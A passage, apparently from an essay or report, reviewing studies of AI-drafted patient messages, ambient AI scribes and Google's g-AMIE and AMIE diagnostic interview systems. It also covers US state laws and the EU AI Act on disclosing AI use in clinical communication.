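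Doctors have not clearly saved time by using AI drafts. In one trial reviewed by Hu and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and change its substance. In another, clinicians saved no time but reported less exhaustion, perhaps because correcting a text feels easier than starting one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, from May 2026, also found that use was low, nearly all drafts needed edits and time savings were inconsistent.

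Poor AI drafts can add to doctors' work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes measuring a draft's quality by how much editing it would need. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians thought that drafts from two systems run by their own institution would need less editing than those from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The comparison covered only 51 messages, and clinicians still had concerns about the medical advice in some of the drafts.

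The most serious risk is that a doctor approves a dangerous draft. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, reviewed by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If a clinic received 1,000 such drafts a month and its doctors caught nine in ten of the dangerous ones, about seven would still reach patients. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but automation bias may grow as drafts improve. A doctor with forty messages to answer also has less time for each one than doctors in the diagnostic trials had for each case.

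### What patients think about drafted replies

Patients have generally liked the drafts. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of an advisory committee, nearly all current or former patients of Duke University's health system. Members read replies to imaginary messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. They preferred the AI's replies, which doctors had checked and barely changed, to those doctors had written. They rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt.

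Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human. Satisfaction was about the same when no author was named as when a human was, probably because people assume a message from their doctor is the doctor's own work. The effect of disclosure did not depend significantly on how serious the message was.

Cavalier and colleagues argue that hospitals should not hide their use of AI from patients, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and already have less power than their clinicians. Disclosure also made little difference to satisfaction in their study, where readers were satisfied with 78% of replies labelled as a computer's and 82% of those labelled as a human's.

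The wording of the notice also matters. Of five possible notices, members most often preferred one stating that Dr T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That would be accurate for the Dutch message about norovirus. If Dr T. had only glanced at a draft and pressed send, the same notice would mislead the patient about who had done the thinking. If Dr T. had checked the draft, a more useful notice would state that software wrote it and that Dr T. checked it.

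### Note-taking tools

Note-taking tools leave the conversation to the doctor and patient, and can free the doctor to look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

Doctors report less burnout and a lighter workload when they use AI scribes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems. After 30 days with the software, the share of those in outpatient clinics who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The clinicians also spent less time on notes after hours and gave patients more of their attention. The study had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may account for some of the change. Randomised trials have also found benefits. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes one with 238 physicians in 14 specialties, in which both of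 the products tested reduced the doctors' sense of workload.

The effect on time is less certain. In the simulated consultations reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, note-writing fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but the visits did not become significantly shorter. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* summarises a randomised trial at an academic centre in which time spent on notes fell by about 9.5%. A doctor who spends two hours a day on notes would save about 11 minutes, or roughly half a minute for each of 20 patients. The gain in attention during the visit may therefore matter more to patients than the time saved.

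The same trial found clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences, which found invented content at a rate of about 1.5% and omissions at 3.5%. If 40 things said in a consultation belonged in the note, and each had a 3.5% chance of being left out, the chance of at least one omission would be 1 − 0.965⁴⁰, or about 76%. Most omissions would be trivial, but one could be a patient's remark that pain wakes them at night.

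Review catches many errors. *For the record*, a September 2026 review, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A doctor who checks the day's notes in the evening has to remember what each patient said. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, from November 2026, calls clinicians' review a fragile safeguard and warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight.

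The patient is often better placed to notice what is missing from the summary. Clinics could show patients the summary before they leave and ask whether it includes what mattered most to them. This would take a minute or two and give patients a second chance to get their reasons into the record that the next doctor relies on.

### An AI interview with a doctor's decision

Google researchers have tested a design that hands the interview to software and keeps the decision for a doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call it guardrailed-AMIE, or g-AMIE. AMIE is the Google system that outscored doctors in the text consultations with actors reported by Tu and colleagues. The new version may not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient.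 A consultation runs as follows:

1. The chatbot asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history, medicines and family until it can form a first list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks further questions to decide between the possibilities, without revealing them.
3. It summarises what it has learned, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
4. A separate program checks every reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain individual advice.
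5. After the interview, another program writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
6. A doctor reads the note beside the transcript, edits the note and the message, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

With g-AMIE, the doctor can do the last step hours later. This is different from services such as Mo, a chatbot run by the health company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over. Mo keeps a doctor closer to the conversation, but it needs doctors to be available whenever patients use it.

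Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors by text, under the same ban on advice, and wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview, and other doctors judged the results.

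| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after the doctor's review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE also covered more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, 64.2% against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. The actors felt more at ease with it and thought it listened better. The reviewing doctors needed about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study had spent on complete text consultations.

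The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. The clinicians were used to speaking with patients and telling them what they thought, and had no training in interviewing by text without giving advice. Saying "I will order blood work", which is a normal part of a doctor's job in a clinic, broke the rules of the trial.

### What the doctors' review added

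The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent evaluators approved of the final decision in half of g-AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately. Similarly, in the diagnostic trials, doctors who could overrule AI did worse than AI alone.

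The reviewing doctors consistently corrected details that the software had made up, and they often added urgent tests or a referral. Some of the apparent harm may reflect differences in taste, since these doctors liked to shorten g-AMIE's long notes and the evaluators may have preferred more detail. Still, even though the doctors were experienced and were told to act as if responsible for the patient, their approval did not ensure that they had improved the decision.

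The doctors complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient. In one case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A single question to the patient could have settled the matter, but the system made it needlessly hard to ask by offering only a message or a full follow-up consultation.

### AI interviews with real patients

A later version of AMIE has interviewed real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston in 2025. Each chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible and warned them to discuss these with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary and then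 saw the patient as usual, so the software's interview supplemented the human conversation.

A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a danger of harm or the patient became distressed, but never had to. The supervising doctor stepped in three times with a question or correction, for example when AMIE referred to a past operation as a future one.

For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its leading diagnosis was right in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally good, but considered the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and better value. However, the clinicians had received AMIE's list before they made their own diagnoses, and in about half the cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE may therefore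 have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers used to measure its accuracy.

Many patients described AMIE as empathetic, and their attitudes to AI became more favourable. Clinicians said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared, which left more time for advice and shared decisions. However, in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having no chance to review the transcript or summary. Patients might then not repeat what they had typed, assuming the doctor already knew it.

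The study had no comparison group and excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language or had only a phone to chat on. Its results support using AI to prepare patients for a visit under close supervision, but they can't show what would happen if nobody watched the chats or if no appointment followed.

### Deciding without talking to the patient

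g-AMIE allows a test of whether human control of the decision depends on a human conversation. If it did, the reviewing doctors should have decided worse when software had conducted the interview. In fact the evaluators approved of their decisions more often after g-AMIE's interviews, in 50% of cases against 40% and 28.3% for the two human groups. For working out what is wrong with a patient, a thorough interview by software served the deciding doctor better than a patchier one by a person.

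The doctors' control was instead weak because they had to decide about someone they could not easily question. A doctor who reads a colleague's note and never meets the patient has the same problem. To control the decision, a doctor therefore needs to be able to get answers from the patient, whoever took the history.

The trial did not test decisions that depend on what the patient values. If g-AMIE had interviewed the 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, it would probably have found out about the ibuprofen, and perhaps about her fear of bleeding. But it could not have discussed the blood thinner with her, so she would have given her reasons before she knew her options. She reconsidered those reasons when she talked to her doctor. A message telling her to start the drug would not have given her that chance unless she knew she could object.

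Shared decision-making therefore needs a conversation after the options are known. A clinic using g-AMIE could require a follow-up consultation whenever a reasonable patient might choose differently from the draft plan. The doctor would briefly discuss the choice with the patient, leaving the longer conversation about symptoms to the software. In principle, a chatbot could also discuss the options and report the patient's answer, and the doctor could still decide. Any objection to that would have to rest on the arguments about trust and dignity, because the doctor might still control the decision.

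The reverse can happen with note-taking tools. A doctor and patient can have an excellent conversation face to face, but if the software leaves the patient's main concern out of the note, that concern may never influence the next doctor's decision. A human conversation is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for human control of the decision, though it is one good way for the patient's reasons to reach the person who decides.

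### Laws about communication

Most rules on clinical AI concern decisions, but some American states have begun to regulate its use in communicating with patients. Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices to disclose when generative AI has produced a message about a patient's health. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

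California exempts a message if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. This makes sense for the Dutch clinician who rewrote the norovirus advice, because that message was in effect the clinician's own. But the exemption also covers a draft that a provider glanced at for five seconds and can claim to have read. An exempt message needs neither the AI notice nor instructions for reaching a human. Cavalier and colleagues found that disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly, so doctors would lose little if California required a short notice on any message that keeps most of an AI draft.

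Illinois has gone much further for therapy. A law that took effect in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and forbids them to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or make independent therapeutic decisions. AI may draft treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them. Therapists may also use AI for administration, and for notes of recorded sessions if the client agrees in writing after learning what the software is for. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

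Illinois therefore separates the two kinds of human control. AI can contribute to the plan if a human approves it, but human approval does not permit AI to conduct the therapy. This is close to the strictest position, that AI should be kept out of the conversation altogether. The case for that position is strongest in therapy, where the conversation is the treatment. The law seems to forbid a licensed therapist to offer a chatbot such as Therabot, even though staff in its trial monitored the replies and contacted patients when something went wrong. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The state has thus protected the meaning of "therapy" more effectively than it has protected people who can't get any, since a lonely person in Illinois can still confide in a general chatbot that no clinician supervises, while a clinic may not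 offer a supervised one.

Two laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 focus on honesty. California now prohibits AI products from using titles, phrases or designs that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with a service or treatment, normally by the day it begins. The Texas law has no exemption like California's for output that a clinician has reviewed, so patients there should learn about AI use more often. But a patient who signs a general notice at her first visit would still not know which of her doctor's later messages began as AI drafts.

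The EU AI Act contains a broader duty, due to apply from 2 August 2026. Makers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty would cover an interview with a system like g-AMIE. It would not cover a message that software drafts and a doctor sends in her own name, because the patient is then, at least formally, dealing with the doctor.
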